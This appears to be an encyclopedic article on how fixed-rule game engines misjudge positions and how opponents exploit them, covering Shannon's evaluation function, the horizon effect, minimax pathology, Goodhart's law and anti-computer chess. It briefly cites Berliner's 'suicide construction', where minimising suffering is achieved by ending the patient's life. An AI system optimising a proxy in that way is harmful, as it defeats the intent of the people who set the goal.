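# How fixed-rule game engines are exploited once their weaknesses are known

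## How a rule-following engine chooses a move, and how its score can mislead it

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, draughts or Go. Classical engines follow rules that people wrote in advance. They look some way ahead, score each position they reach, and play the move that leads to the best score. The score is an estimate of the real chance of winning from that position, which the program cannot compute. The estimate is usually accurate enough for the engine to play well, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, an engine of this kind, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match. In some positions the estimate is wrong, and because the rules stay the same from game to game, the engine makes the same mistake every time.

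A blind spot is a kind of position that an engine reliably misjudges, and an exploit is a repeatable way of steering the engine into one and taking advantage of the mistake. Since the 1970s, human players, rival programmers and, more recently, other programs have searched for exploits. Designers have responded with patches, which are changes to the program that remove a known blind spot. Most of the strongest engines now hold their scoring rule in a neural network trained on games or positions, but the older, hand-written design is still the best place to start because anyone can read its parts.

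### Scoring a position

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the plan of the classical engine in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He began with Nim, a game in which a machine can work out exactly who is winning and needs no estimated score. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. A player can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, which puts two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose against correct play. A machine that applies this test after each of its possible moves plays perfectly, and Westinghouse exhibited one at the New York World's Fair.

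In principle, chess must have such a function too. Every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly, and one could find out which by following every line to its end. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 lines from the starting position, assuming about 30 legal moves a turn and a game of 40 moves. A machine checking a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

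So the engine makes do with an approximation, which programmers call the evaluation function. Shannon's example, with Δ standing for White's number minus Black's, comes to this:

score = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + …

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. Δ means White's count minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 when White has a queen and Black has none. A queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3. The king's value of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else on the board. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. In f(P), the total score, P stands for the position rather than pawns. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one more isolated pawn than Black, and six fewer legal moves,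 the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 0.6, or +0.9, and the engine treats White as nearly a pawn ahead.

Later engines used dozens or hundreds of terms where Shannon had used a handful, but most still measured features of the position, multiplied each by a weight, and added the results. When people choose the terms and weights, the evaluation is hard-coded. Material normally dominates it. The positional terms together seldom add up to more than the value of a pawn, so the engine will make almost any positional concession to win one.

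Shannon knew that the 0.5 and 0.1 in his formula were rough guesses. The chess principles behind the terms were generalisations from many games, with "only a kind of statistical validity", and he thought a counterexample could probably be found for any of them.

### Looking ahead

An evaluation function is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces. When White's queen captures Black's, White is nine points ahead until Black recaptures on the next move. Shannon proposed that the program play out the exchange first and score the positions at the end.

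The procedure is called minimax. The program lists White's possible moves and, for each of them, Black's possible replies. It scores all the resulting positions. For each White move it keeps only the lowest score, on the assumption that Black will pick the reply that hurts White most, and then it plays the move whose lowest score is highest. In symbols, it chooses the move i that maximises

min over j of f(P_ij),

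where P_ij is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j. Shannon drew a small case with three White moves, three replies to each, and so nine final positions. The lowest scores in the three groups were +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1. It makes no difference how good the other positions in the −7 group are for White, because Black would not allow them.

The program can repeat the same step to any depth. Programmers count depth in plies, a ply being one move by one player. Shannon estimated that searching six plies, three moves for each side, would require about a billion evaluations, which at a microsecond each would take more than 16 minutes for one move. He called a program that searches every line to the same depth "type A" and expected it to play weakly because it would stop in the middle of exchanges. His improved "type B" used a second function to test whether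 a position was stable, and kept searching, to a limit of perhaps ten moves, while any piece could be captured profitably. It also dropped lines that looked pointless. Any depth limit leaves some consequences unexamined, and the resulting mistakes are called the horizon effect.

A minimax engine predicts its opponent's moves using its own evaluation function with the sign reversed. A real opponent may evaluate positions better. When such a player gives up a pawn for an attack that takes fifteen moves to develop, the engine's search includes the sacrifice but ranks it as a mistake.

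### The opening book and the fifty-move rule

Most classical engines play the first moves of a game from an opening book, a stored table of moves, instead of searching. They start searching when the opponent plays a move outside the table or the stored line ends. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings, and pointed out that masters also play the opening from memory. At the second World Computer Chess Championship, in 1977, 14 of the 16 programs had a book. The moves in a book normally come from human practice, not from the engine's score, so a program can leave its book in a position that its own formula would never have led it to and that it may not handle well.

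Under *Article 9* of the international chess federation (FIDE)'s laws, a player whose turn it is may claim a draw if the last fifty moves by each side included no capture and no pawn move. After seventy-five such moves by each side, the game is drawn automatically, unless the last move gave checkmate. The rule stops a player from shuffling pieces forever in a position that nobody can win.

The arrangement of the pieces does not show how close a game is to a draw under the fifty-move rule. Shannon therefore included the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move in his definition of a position, though his sample formula has no term for it. A side that is a rook ahead but can make no progress scores the same +5 after forty moves without a capture or pawn move as it does after ten. The score falls to zero, the value of a draw, only when the search looks far enough ahead to reach the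 fiftieth move.

### A pawn that costs games

Suppose an engine must choose between move A, which wins a pawn and scores +1, and move B, which wins nothing and scores 0. It plays A because the score is higher, even though it goes on to win 40% of its games after A and 55% after B. (These figures are invented and ignore draws.) The score may be misleading because the pawn stands in a corner from which the capturing queen will need six moves to escape, and the search stops after four. If the same position arises in the next game, the engine will play A again because its program hasn't changed.

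How many wins the engine loses to this error depends on the opponent. If the choice comes up by accident in one game out of fifty, the engine loses 0.3 wins per hundred games, too few for a designer to notice in a table of test results. If an opponent can offer A in every game, the engine loses 15 wins per hundred, so a program that would have won 55 to 45 loses 40 to 60 instead. The error in the score is the same size in both cases, but it occurs fifty times as often in the second.

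Shannon anticipated a crude version of this. His machine would always make the same move in the same position, so a person who had beaten it once could repeat the same moves and win every time. As precautions, he suggested letting the machine pick at random among moves with nearly equal scores and storing several openings. These would disrupt an exact replay but do little about the pawn in the corner, since A and B are a whole pawn apart and a random choice among near-equal moves would never select B. An opponent could still exploit the machine by making the same kind of offer in a different game.

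### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem in central banking. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which the economist Charles Goodhart first presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, discusses Britain's troubled experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971. Central banks in several countries had set targets for whichever measure of the money supply had most closely tracked national income, but in many cases the relationship broke down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, adds that the breakdown was most extreme in the measures chosen as targets, and that the law began as a throwaway line. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from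 *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities.

The value of a chess piece is a regularity of this sort. Players arrived at 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn from games in which both sides were trying to win and material was one consideration among several. An engine instead searches perhaps a billion positions for the one with the highest material count.

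*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that relying on a proxy goes wrong. In the paper, G is the true goal, M is the proxy, or measurable stand-in, and someone accepts only states of the world where M is above some threshold. For an engine, G is the chance of winning, M is the evaluation function, and the states are positions.

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so choosing a high proxy also chooses a high error. The best-scoring of thirty chess moves is, as a rule, a decent move that the formula happens to overrate.
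- Extremal: selection leads to unusual states, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. An engine goes on collecting pawns on one side of the board until its king, on the other side, has no defenders.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks the connection that made it informative. Players with the better game tend to have more legal moves, but an engine that brings its queen out on the second move gets the legal moves without the better game.
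- Adversarial: somebody with different aims takes advantage of the choice of proxy. An opponent leaves a pawn where the engine can take it, because the engine counts pawns.

In the regressional variant, the score M is a move's true value G plus a random error e. If G and e both follow bell curves of equal spread around zero, a move that scores +2 is worth only +1 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this overestimate as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. It suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to mark down every score to allow for the error. In an engine, halving all the scores makes them accurate on average but leaves the moves in the same order, so the engine plays the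 same move as before. The choice changes only if the designer knows that the score is less reliable in some kinds of position than in others, and marks those down further.

Extremal failures take two forms, and both occur in chess. In the first, the formula is too simple for the whole range. Shannon's formula adds 0.1 for every extra legal move, though the fiftieth is probably worth less than the tenth. In the second, the position belongs to a different regime. In a closed position, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room to act, a rook with no open line may do less than a knight, but the material count still values the rook at five points and the knight at three.

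*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimising a flawed measure can either bring the goal no further benefit (the weak form of the law) or harm it (the strong form), depending on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible, favour the strong form. A chess engine's material count surely has long tails before any search, since a player can be a queen ahead and face mate next move. Search removes only the cases where the mate lies within its depth.

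### Errors the search finds and errors the opponent finds

Only the adversarial variant needs a second player, since in the other three the engine's own choice of moves causes the failure. This difference appears throughout the history of these programs.

If an evaluation function scores thirty moves of exactly equal value, each with an independent random error of typically half a pawn, the highest score will be about one pawn too high on average. This does no harm if the moves really are equal, but if one is a blunder with a large enough error in its favour, the engine will choose it. The search tends to select overrated positions because it compares a great many and keeps those with the highest scores. The minimising half of minimax has the opposite effect, because the replies it assigns to the opponent tend to be those whose errors count against the engine. It is hard to work out from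 theory alone how the two effects balance in a working program.

An opponent can also steer the engine into error by learning which positions it misjudges, perhaps from the program's code or just from playing it, and then heading for them on purpose. The offer of move A above is an example. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the adversarial variant, the opponent's aim need not be any good in itself. Leaving pawns open to capture is a poor policy against most players, and it works against the engine only because the engine chooses moves by a score that includes pawns.

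The two failures should show up differently in results. An engine misled by scoring errors that its own search finds will be misled against any opponent, even one who has never played it. An engine that opponents steer into such errors can have an excellent record against strangers but a dismal one against a single person who knows it well. The two failures often occur together, because the player who leaves the pawn is relying on the engine's search to find it.

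### Fixed, imperfect, known

A common explanation of why such engines can be exploited combines three properties: the program follows a fixed rule, the rule is not quite right, and the opponent knows it. All three appear in Shannon's paper. He considered the machine's chief weakness to be that it could not learn from its mistakes, since only a change to the program could improve its play. He acknowledged that its principles had exceptions. He also noted that the designer could in theory calculate the machine's move in any position, though this would take far too long during a game.

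A game engine can have any two of three properties, being fixed, imperfect and known to its opponents, without having the third. The Nim machine follows a fixed rule that anyone can look up, but the rule has no errors. A chess program whose author rewrites it after each defeat is imperfect, and its regular opponents may know it well, but it doesn't stay fixed for long. A new program whose workings are secret is fixed and imperfect but not known, at least until somebody beats it and records the moves.

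Opponents also differ in how much they know about an engine. One may have the whole formula with its weights, another may have noticed only that the machine takes pawns, and a third may remember a single won game without understanding why it worked. Game theorists avoid the question of what the opponent knows by measuring a strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. A tournament engine, though, meets particular opponents who have a limited number of games to find a weakness, and its designer may patch it overnight. We can use its record against them to test which of the three properties matters. The earliest cases are programs that went wrong before anyone had tried to make them.

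## When search exposes the flaws in its own scoring rule, 1973 to 1983

In the early 1970s the best chess programs searched about five plies deep and had hardly improved since 1968. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, a former world correspondence chess champion, thought their basic design was at fault. He named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Programmers had noticed examples since the 1950s, but nobody had set out the causes. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), contains the fullest account.

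The effect arises because the program scores only the positions where its search stops. A loss one move beyond that point does not affect the score, so the score does not distinguish a line that prevents the loss from one that only delays it. If the program can delay the loss of a bishop by giving up a pawn, it gives up the pawn.

### The doomed bishop

In Berliner's best-known example, White is to move and has a bishop on a4, under attack from a black pawn on b5. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then advances another pawn to c4 and traps it there. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 magazine article, gives the moves in modern notation. With a three-ply search, the calculation runs like this:

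1. The program examines 1.Bb3. Black answers 1...c4, and whatever White does next, the bishop falls. On Shannon's scale the score is −3.
2. It also examines 1.e5, which attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and is no worse off. Black does better with 1...dxe5, which wins a pawn, and White continues 2.Bb3. The search has reached three plies and stops. Black has no capture that wins the bishop, so the score is −1.
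3. Since −1 is better than −3, White plays 1.e5 and loses a pawn.
4. After 1...dxe5 the program searches again, now from two plies further on, and finds that 2.Bb3 c4 loses the bishop. But in the line 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, White gives up a rook for a bishop, a loss of only two points, and the search again stops just before ...c4. White plays 2.Rxd7.
5. After 2...Nxd7 3.Bb3, Black plays 3...c4 and wins the bishop anyway.

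White has lost about six points of material instead of three, even though each choice was the best available by the program's own score. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. He called it the negative horizon effect, in which the program makes diversions that appear to prevent an unavoidable loss but only delay it.

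In *Computer Backgammon*, a *Scientific American* article, Berliner (1980) described a chess pawn ending in which both sides are about to promote a pawn to a queen. White moves first and will come out two pawns ahead with a won game. But a three-ply search gives a higher score to a line in which White gives up a pawn with check, Black's king takes it, and White promotes on the third ply. Black's promotion would come on the fourth ply, beyond the search, so White is scored as a queen ahead. On the next turn, the same calculation leads the program to offer a second pawn.

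### Taking a gain too early

In the positive horizon effect, the program takes an advantage at once, in a poor form, because a better version lies beyond its search. In one of Berliner's positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two steps from promotion, against a knight. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn forces Black to give up the knight for it. White is then further ahead in material but has to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Two quiet bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, would have forced the pawn through to become a queen. The program doesn't play them because the promotion would come after the last move it searches.

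The positive form can also involve a false gain. An evaluation function may give a bonus for a knight on the central square e5 even though Black can drive it away with a pawn. If White moves the knight there at once, a five-ply search includes the pawn move. So the program first exchanges pawns and rooks, which uses up four plies, and moves the knight to e5 on the fifth. The score then includes the bonus but not Black's reply. After Black's next move, the search reaches that reply and the bonus disappears, but White cannot take back the exchange it has already made.

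### Quiescence search and extensions

The usual repair, which develops Shannon's idea of playing out exchanges before scoring, is the quiescence search. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program continues with a restricted set of moves, usually captures, until the position is quiet. Nobody has to capture in chess, so the player to move can also stop and accept the score as it stands. If f(P) is the score of position P from that player's side, the quiescence score is

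q(P) = max( f(P), max over captures c of −q(P after c) ).

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next.

Quiescence search doesn't save the bishop on a4. The program in that example already had one, which is how it found that the bishop was lost after ...c4. But ...c4 isn't a capture, so the quiescence search doesn't consider it. A delaying move can therefore push a problem out of the main search, which considers every move, and into the quiescence search, which considers only captures. Designers can add checks or attacks on trapped pieces to the quiescence search, but they have to leave out most moves for it to finish in time.

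Another repair is to extend the search along promising lines. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of 1967 looked two plies further whenever it found a new best line, to test whether the advantage lasted. In the bishop example, this extension reaches ...c4, and the program rejects 1.e5. It still misses a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Berliner thought that programmers had overlooked this because their programs lost most games for cruder reasons. In Go, the delay can be much longer. In a pattern called a ladder, a player can keep doomed stones alive move after move across the whole board, but loses more of them at the end.

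Berliner's own solution was to apply the same rules throughout the search and follow each line until the position had settled. His program CAPS-II, which considered few moves but could follow them for ten plies, solved some tactical problems that its rivals could not, but it did not play complete games well. The programs that won tournaments in the following years searched as many positions as they could, even when this required a faster, less accurate evaluation function.

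### The blemish effect in backgammon

Berliner then took up backgammon, where he could study an evaluation function without interference from search. Each roll has 21 possible results, and each result can be played in about 20 ways, so looking ahead even one ply means examining more than 400 continuations. His program BKG listed the legal plays for its roll, scored the position after each, and chose the play with the highest score.

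Until the end of 1976, BKG used a single weighted sum like Shannon's to score positions in which the two sides' pieces were still in contact. A fixed weight can express only a feature's average importance, which in backgammon varies greatly. Blocking matters a lot while the opposing pieces still have to get past each other, but once they have passed, the game is a pure race. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, therefore divided positions into classes, each with its own formula. BKG played better but made new mistakes at the boundaries between classes. It would hold on to a blockade when it should have switched to a race it was winning, because the formula for races gave no credit for the blockade.

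Berliner tried adding special terms that applied only when a play crossed a boundary, but this gave the same position different scores depending on how the game had reached it. Next he had the program choose the best play within each class and compare those plays by their estimated chances of winning. In one example with a roll of 6-1, running with a single piece gave White a 48% chance of winning, and moving up two pieces together gave 57%. This put every class on the same scale, though he admitted that the input probabilities in the example were crude.

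*On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (Berliner, 1979) provided the lasting solution and named the fault the blemish effect. When a small change in the position causes a large change in the score, the program makes that change as soon as it can if the score will rise, and delays it as long as it can if the score will fall. The result looks like the horizon effect, but BKG made these mistakes without any search.

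A sudden jump in the scoring rule can make a chess program play badly. A king is usually safest in a corner in the middlegame and most useful in the centre in the endgame. To use invented figures, suppose a program gives a cornered king +0.5 in the middlegame and −0.5 in the endgame, and that the endgame begins when the pieces other than kings and pawns are worth less than 30 points. With 32 points left, an exchange of rooks takes the total to 22 and lowers the score by one pawn. The program will accept any smaller loss to avoid the exchange. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) gives a position in which White moves a rook away from such an exchange. The move strengthens Black's rook, and the endgame arrives anyway.

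Berliner's repair was to let the weights change gradually. He wrote the evaluation as

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ,

where each F measures a feature and each A, which he called an application coefficient, is a weight that varies slowly as the game goes on. In the king example, the weight can follow the share of the original 62 points of pieces that is still on the board. The king's term then slides from +0.5 to −0.5 over the whole game, and the same exchange of rooks changes it by about a sixth of a pawn. According to Berliner, the exact shape of the curve made little difference. (The chess program Crafty had similar jumps removed in the 1990s.)

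Even a smooth scoring rule can fail if the program can move a weight in a direction the designer didn't intend. Berliner's example is a rule to minimise suffering, S = I × D, where I is the intensity of pain and D its duration. If the pain is hard to relieve, the quickest way to reduce S is to end the patient's life, which brings D to zero. He called this a suicide construction. His remedy was to calculate such a variable once, from the current position on the board, and keep it fixed while comparing moves, so that the program couldn't improve a move's score by changing the variable.

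BKG went from solving 45% of the problems in an intermediate textbook to solving 66%. Its share of the points against the best commercial backgammon machine rose from 56% to 78%, and the new program took about 62% of the points against the old one. Smoothing may not account for all of the improvement, because the later versions also had several more months of work, but Berliner wrote that they contained little additional knowledge of the game. In July 1979 BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1 in an exhibition match, though it had some luck with the dice.

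### Why the highest score is usually too high

The horizon and blemish effects come from particular features of a program's rules. Random errors in scoring also mislead a program, because the highest of several scores is usually an overestimate. This overestimate grows with the number of moves being compared.

Suppose a player has b moves, all truly worth 0, and the evaluation function adds an error of +1 or −1 to each, independently and with equal probability. The highest score is −1 only if every error is −1, which happens with probability 2^(−b). Otherwise it is +1. The expected highest score is therefore

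(1 − 2^(−b)) − 2^(−b) = 1 − 2^(1−b).

For one move this is 0, as it should be. For two moves it is 0.5, for three 0.75 and for ten 0.998.

A similar calculation gives the chance of a blunder. Suppose one move is sound and worth 0, and the other n are blunders worth −1, with the same errors as before. The program picks a blunder when the sound move's error is −1 and at least one blunder's error is +1. The probability is ½(1 − 2^(−n)), or 25% with one blunder available, 44% with three and almost 50% with ten. The program therefore goes wrong more often when there are more blunders available, even though its evaluation function is just as accurate.

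Donald Beal, a computer scientist at the University of London, and a colleague found in 1994 that minimax search improved play even when the scores at the end of the search were random. The formula above may explain why. A player with ten moves gets a higher top score, on average, than a player with three, so the search in effect rewards mobility, as Shannon's formula did.

With several plies of search, one player's choices raise the score and the other's lower it. If every position offers three moves and the true values are all 0, the score the search returns averages +0.75 after one ply, −0.34 after two, +0.93 after three, −0.79 after four and +0.998 after five, when nearly every search returns +1. The average moves towards the extreme that favours whichever player moves last in the search.

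### When deeper search makes worse decisions

Programmers assumed that deeper search gave better moves, and chess tournament results supported this. Around 1980, Beal and the University of Maryland's Dana Nau each tried to prove it and found simple model games where it was false. This failure became known as minimax pathology.

Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints his original analysis. He assumed that every position has the same number of moves, b, and is a win for one side or the other. He also assumed that the share of lost positions, k, is the same at every depth, and that the evaluation function labels each position "won" or "lost" with a small error rate, ε, that doesn't depend on the true value. A position is lost only if every move leads to a win for the opponent, so k = (1 − k)^b, which gives k ≈ 0.382 when b = 2.

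From these assumptions one can work out what a single ply of search does to the error rate when b is 2:

- In 38.2% of positions, the player to move is lost. If the program misjudges either of the two positions that can follow, it will take the position for a win, so the error rate is about 2ε.
- In 47.2%, exactly one move wins. The program goes wrong if it misjudges the position after that move, so the error rate is about ε.
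- In the remaining 14.6%, both moves win. The program would have to misjudge both, and the chance of that is negligible.

The overall error rate is 0.382 × 2ε + 0.472 × ε, or about 1.24ε, so searching makes the evaluation less reliable. Searching six plies raises a 1% error rate to about 3.6%. Beal had hoped for the opposite and called the result disappointing.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a more general result for an infinite family of games with a regular structure. He too assumed that there are no draws and that errors are independent, but he let the evaluation function return any whole number from 0 to some maximum. In his games, whenever the choice matters, m of the moves are correct and n are wrong. For almost every evaluation function, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the probability of choosing correctly approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets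 deeper, which is the same as picking moves at random. This happens because deep minimax values cluster, as in the three-move calculation above, until all the moves have the same score and the program has to choose among them at random. A search that reaches the end of the game still finds the right move because it doesn't rely on estimates.

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) tested whether this could happen with a sensible evaluation function, using a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The game starts with a board of squares marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board.

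Nau compared this with an "incremental game" that has the same moves and evaluation function. Each move in it has a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square is a 1 only if the values along the path to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to be similarly strong. The table gives the probability of a correct decision with 14 moves left, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses. The figures for Pearl's game come from exact calculation and those for the incremental game from 3,200 simulated games.

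| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.580 | 0.922 |
| 8 | 0.562 | 0.959 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.981 |

In Pearl's game, a 12-ply search does no better than tossing a coin, even though the evaluation function becomes much more accurate near the end of the game. With a one-ply search, the function gives the right move 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% of the time with three left. Deeper searches used the more accurate scores from later in the game but still made worse choices.

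Deeper search became harmful in Pearl's game when players had more moves to choose from. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated both games with six moves left. With two options a turn, searching four plies instead of one raised the share of correct decisions in Pearl's game from 81% to 83%. With six options, the deeper search lowered that share from 62% to 57% in Pearl's game but raised it from 98.5% to 99.9% in the incremental game. Nau also tried replacing minimax with a rule that treats scores as probabilities of winning and combines them by multiplication. This removed the pathology, but the new rule won only slightly more often than minimax over 3,200 games.

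### Why chess programs gain from depth

Nau's incremental game suggests one explanation, which Beal and, separately, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams also proposed in 1982. In real games, positions one move apart tend to have similar values. A player with a winning position usually has several winning moves, so misjudging one does little damage. In the two-move model, the error rate grows with depth because 76% of won positions have only one winning move. If that share were below half, the error rate would shrink with depth.

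Pearl doubted that this was enough for chess, where a single bad move can ruin almost any good position. The two-move model gives his doubt some support, because with 30 moves to choose from, the same calculation requires that fewer than one won position in 30 depend on a single winning move. That is a strict condition for chess. For one class of games, he showed that the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with every extra ply to avoid pathology. He thought the answer lay in traps, his term for blunders that end the game early. When a search reaches a checkmate, it can score that position exactly and the positions just before it reliably. When he added endings at random throughout his model games, the pathology disappeared. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, supported this by changing the evaluation function instead of the game. Once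 the function checked for certain forced wins, deeper search no longer made decisions worse.

More than twenty years after Beal's first analysis, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, tested these ideas on a real ending, king and rook against king. They took a table of the exact number of moves to checkmate for all 28,056 distinct positions, added random errors to the numbers, and ran minimax searches up to 32 plies deep. The ending has both proposed safeguards, because neighbouring positions have similar values and White can blunder the rook away or give stalemate. Even so, deeper search did little to reduce the average error of the scores and often increased it.

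The cause was the overestimate that comes from choosing the best of several noisy scores. White made the last choice in every search and took the lowest number of moves to mate, so the results were too optimistic. Black's choices higher up couldn't undo this, because by then nearly all the available numbers were too low. But the shift was roughly the same for every position, so it left the order of the moves mostly unchanged. When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the shift, the remaining error fell sharply with depth. White's play also improved with depth, up to a limit that depended on the size of the original errors. When these errors were typically more than about three moves, White failed to give checkmate within 50 moves however deep the search went.

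### An opponent who knows the search depth

Searching deeper improves decisions on average, but an opponent can look for positions where it doesn't. Friedel tested the chess computers of 1983 with a position in which White, with only a king and a bishop, can immediately capture a knight in the corner but then loses to Black's remaining pawns. Playing White against the Sensory 9, a popular machine, on one of its lower levels, he left the knight alone and moved his king one square further away.

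From there the king needed two moves to take the knight. The machine could have won by bringing its own king forward, but its search showed that this lost the knight. If it first gave up a pawn, the bishop had to use a move to take it, and the capture of the knight fell outside the search. The machine gave up the pawn, then another two moves later for the same reason, and the game was a draw. Friedel had moved his king away on purpose. If the king had stayed next to the knight, the search would have shown that the knight was lost whatever the machine did, and the machine would have played the winning move.

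## Strong players against chess computers, 1978 to 2003

Friedel saved a lost ending because he knew how far ahead his machine searched. To beat a strong program over a whole game, a player needed a style that kept producing positions the program evaluated wrongly. Chess players call this anti-computer chess. David Levy, a British international master (the title below grandmaster), developed it in the 1970s, and stronger players added to it over the next 25 years.

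### What each part of the style targets

Levy's own method was to wait, which he described in a magazine column as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully" (Levy, 1978). A program has to move every turn, and when its search finds nothing to win or lose, it chooses a move using small positional terms, the roughest guesses in its evaluation formula. It may push a pawn in front of its king to gain a tenth of a point, and the pawn can never move back. Müller and Schaeffer (2018) note in *Man Versus Machine* that programs often weakened themselves in quiet positions and that the small mistakes added up.

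A player can exploit a program's fixed piece values by locking the pawns. Müller and Schaeffer give the example of a black bishop on h8 behind white pawns on f6, g5 and h4. The bishop may never get out, but a plain material count still gives it full value. Locked pawns also reduce the number of captures and checks, which programs calculate well. The remaining play is manoeuvring behind the pawns, which requires judging where the pieces should stand when the position eventually opens.

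A player can exploit a chess computer's limited search depth with a slow plan. Ten quiet moves by one side, with the opponent's replies in between, take 19 plies. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that their machine searched every line to an average of 12.2 plies in three minutes. It could follow some lines to an estimated 40 plies, but it gave the extra depth mainly to forcing moves, such as checks and threats, and little to plans made of quiet moves.

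An odd move on the second or third turn takes the program out of its opening book early, so it has to rely on its own formula sooner. But the player also loses the benefit of their own preparation, and the odd move may be worse than the usual one.

David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, preferred to offer a pawn and then attack the king, because programs gave material a lot of weight. He scored 11½ out of 12 across the 1992 and 1993 Aegon tournaments, held annually in The Hague, where every game paired a person with a program. In one of those games, the program Hitech captured a pawn with a rook that could not get out. The material looked level, but Hitech was effectively playing without the rook.

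The best-known matches ended as follows, with the human player's score first.

| Year | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Levy – Chess 4.7 | 3½–1½ |
| 1984 | Levy – Cray Blitz | 4–0 |
| 1989 | Levy – Deep Thought | 0–4 |
| 1996 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov – X3D Fritz | 2–2 |

### Levy's bet and the end of his run

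In 1968 Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. By 1978 the stake was £1,250 and his opponent was Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, which ran on a mainframe in Minnesota and sent its moves to Toronto by telephone. Levy misjudged a sacrifice in the first game and drew only because the program failed to win an ending with three extra pawns. He won the second and third games by playing quiet moves and waiting for the program to weaken its own position.

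He then needed only half a point from three games to keep his money, so in the fourth game he experimented by ignoring strategy and trying to out-calculate the program in forced lines. He overlooked several moves the program found, and lost. In the fifth he went back to waiting and won. He won all three games in which he reported using this method. One match is a small sample, but it is unusually good evidence because the same player met the same program with and without the method.

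The method was also easy to teach. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) quotes the computer scientist Donald Michie on an informal game against Deep Thought, which in 1988 had become the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Levy briefed Dominic Lawson, a former county player far below grandmaster strength, for about an hour. Lawson ran short of time and lost the 30-minute game, but by then his waiting moves had put the machine in serious trouble. Michie said that the style did not work against human masters, and warned that a player winning this way might be tempted into tactics and get lost in the calculations.

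Levy lost all four games to Deep Thought in 1989, but this doesn't show that the blind spot had gone, because several other things had changed. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, and Levy had not played seriously for more than ten years. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, one of the machine's operators later told him that the team had added 30 evaluation terms before the match. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had easily beaten Deep Thought in a two-game match the same year. A player still had to survive the tactics long enough for the slow plan to work, and by 1989 this took someone much stronger than Levy.

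### Repairs on the way to Deep Blue

Opponents kept finding the same weaknesses in Deep Thought after IBM hired members of its team in 1989. At a conference in Sydney in 1991, the Australian master Darryl Johansen locked the centre with a pawn on his seventh move, although his pieces were not well placed to support it. Black's only active plan was to advance the f-pawn, but Deep Thought made waiting moves while Johansen built up a decisive attack on the other side of the board.

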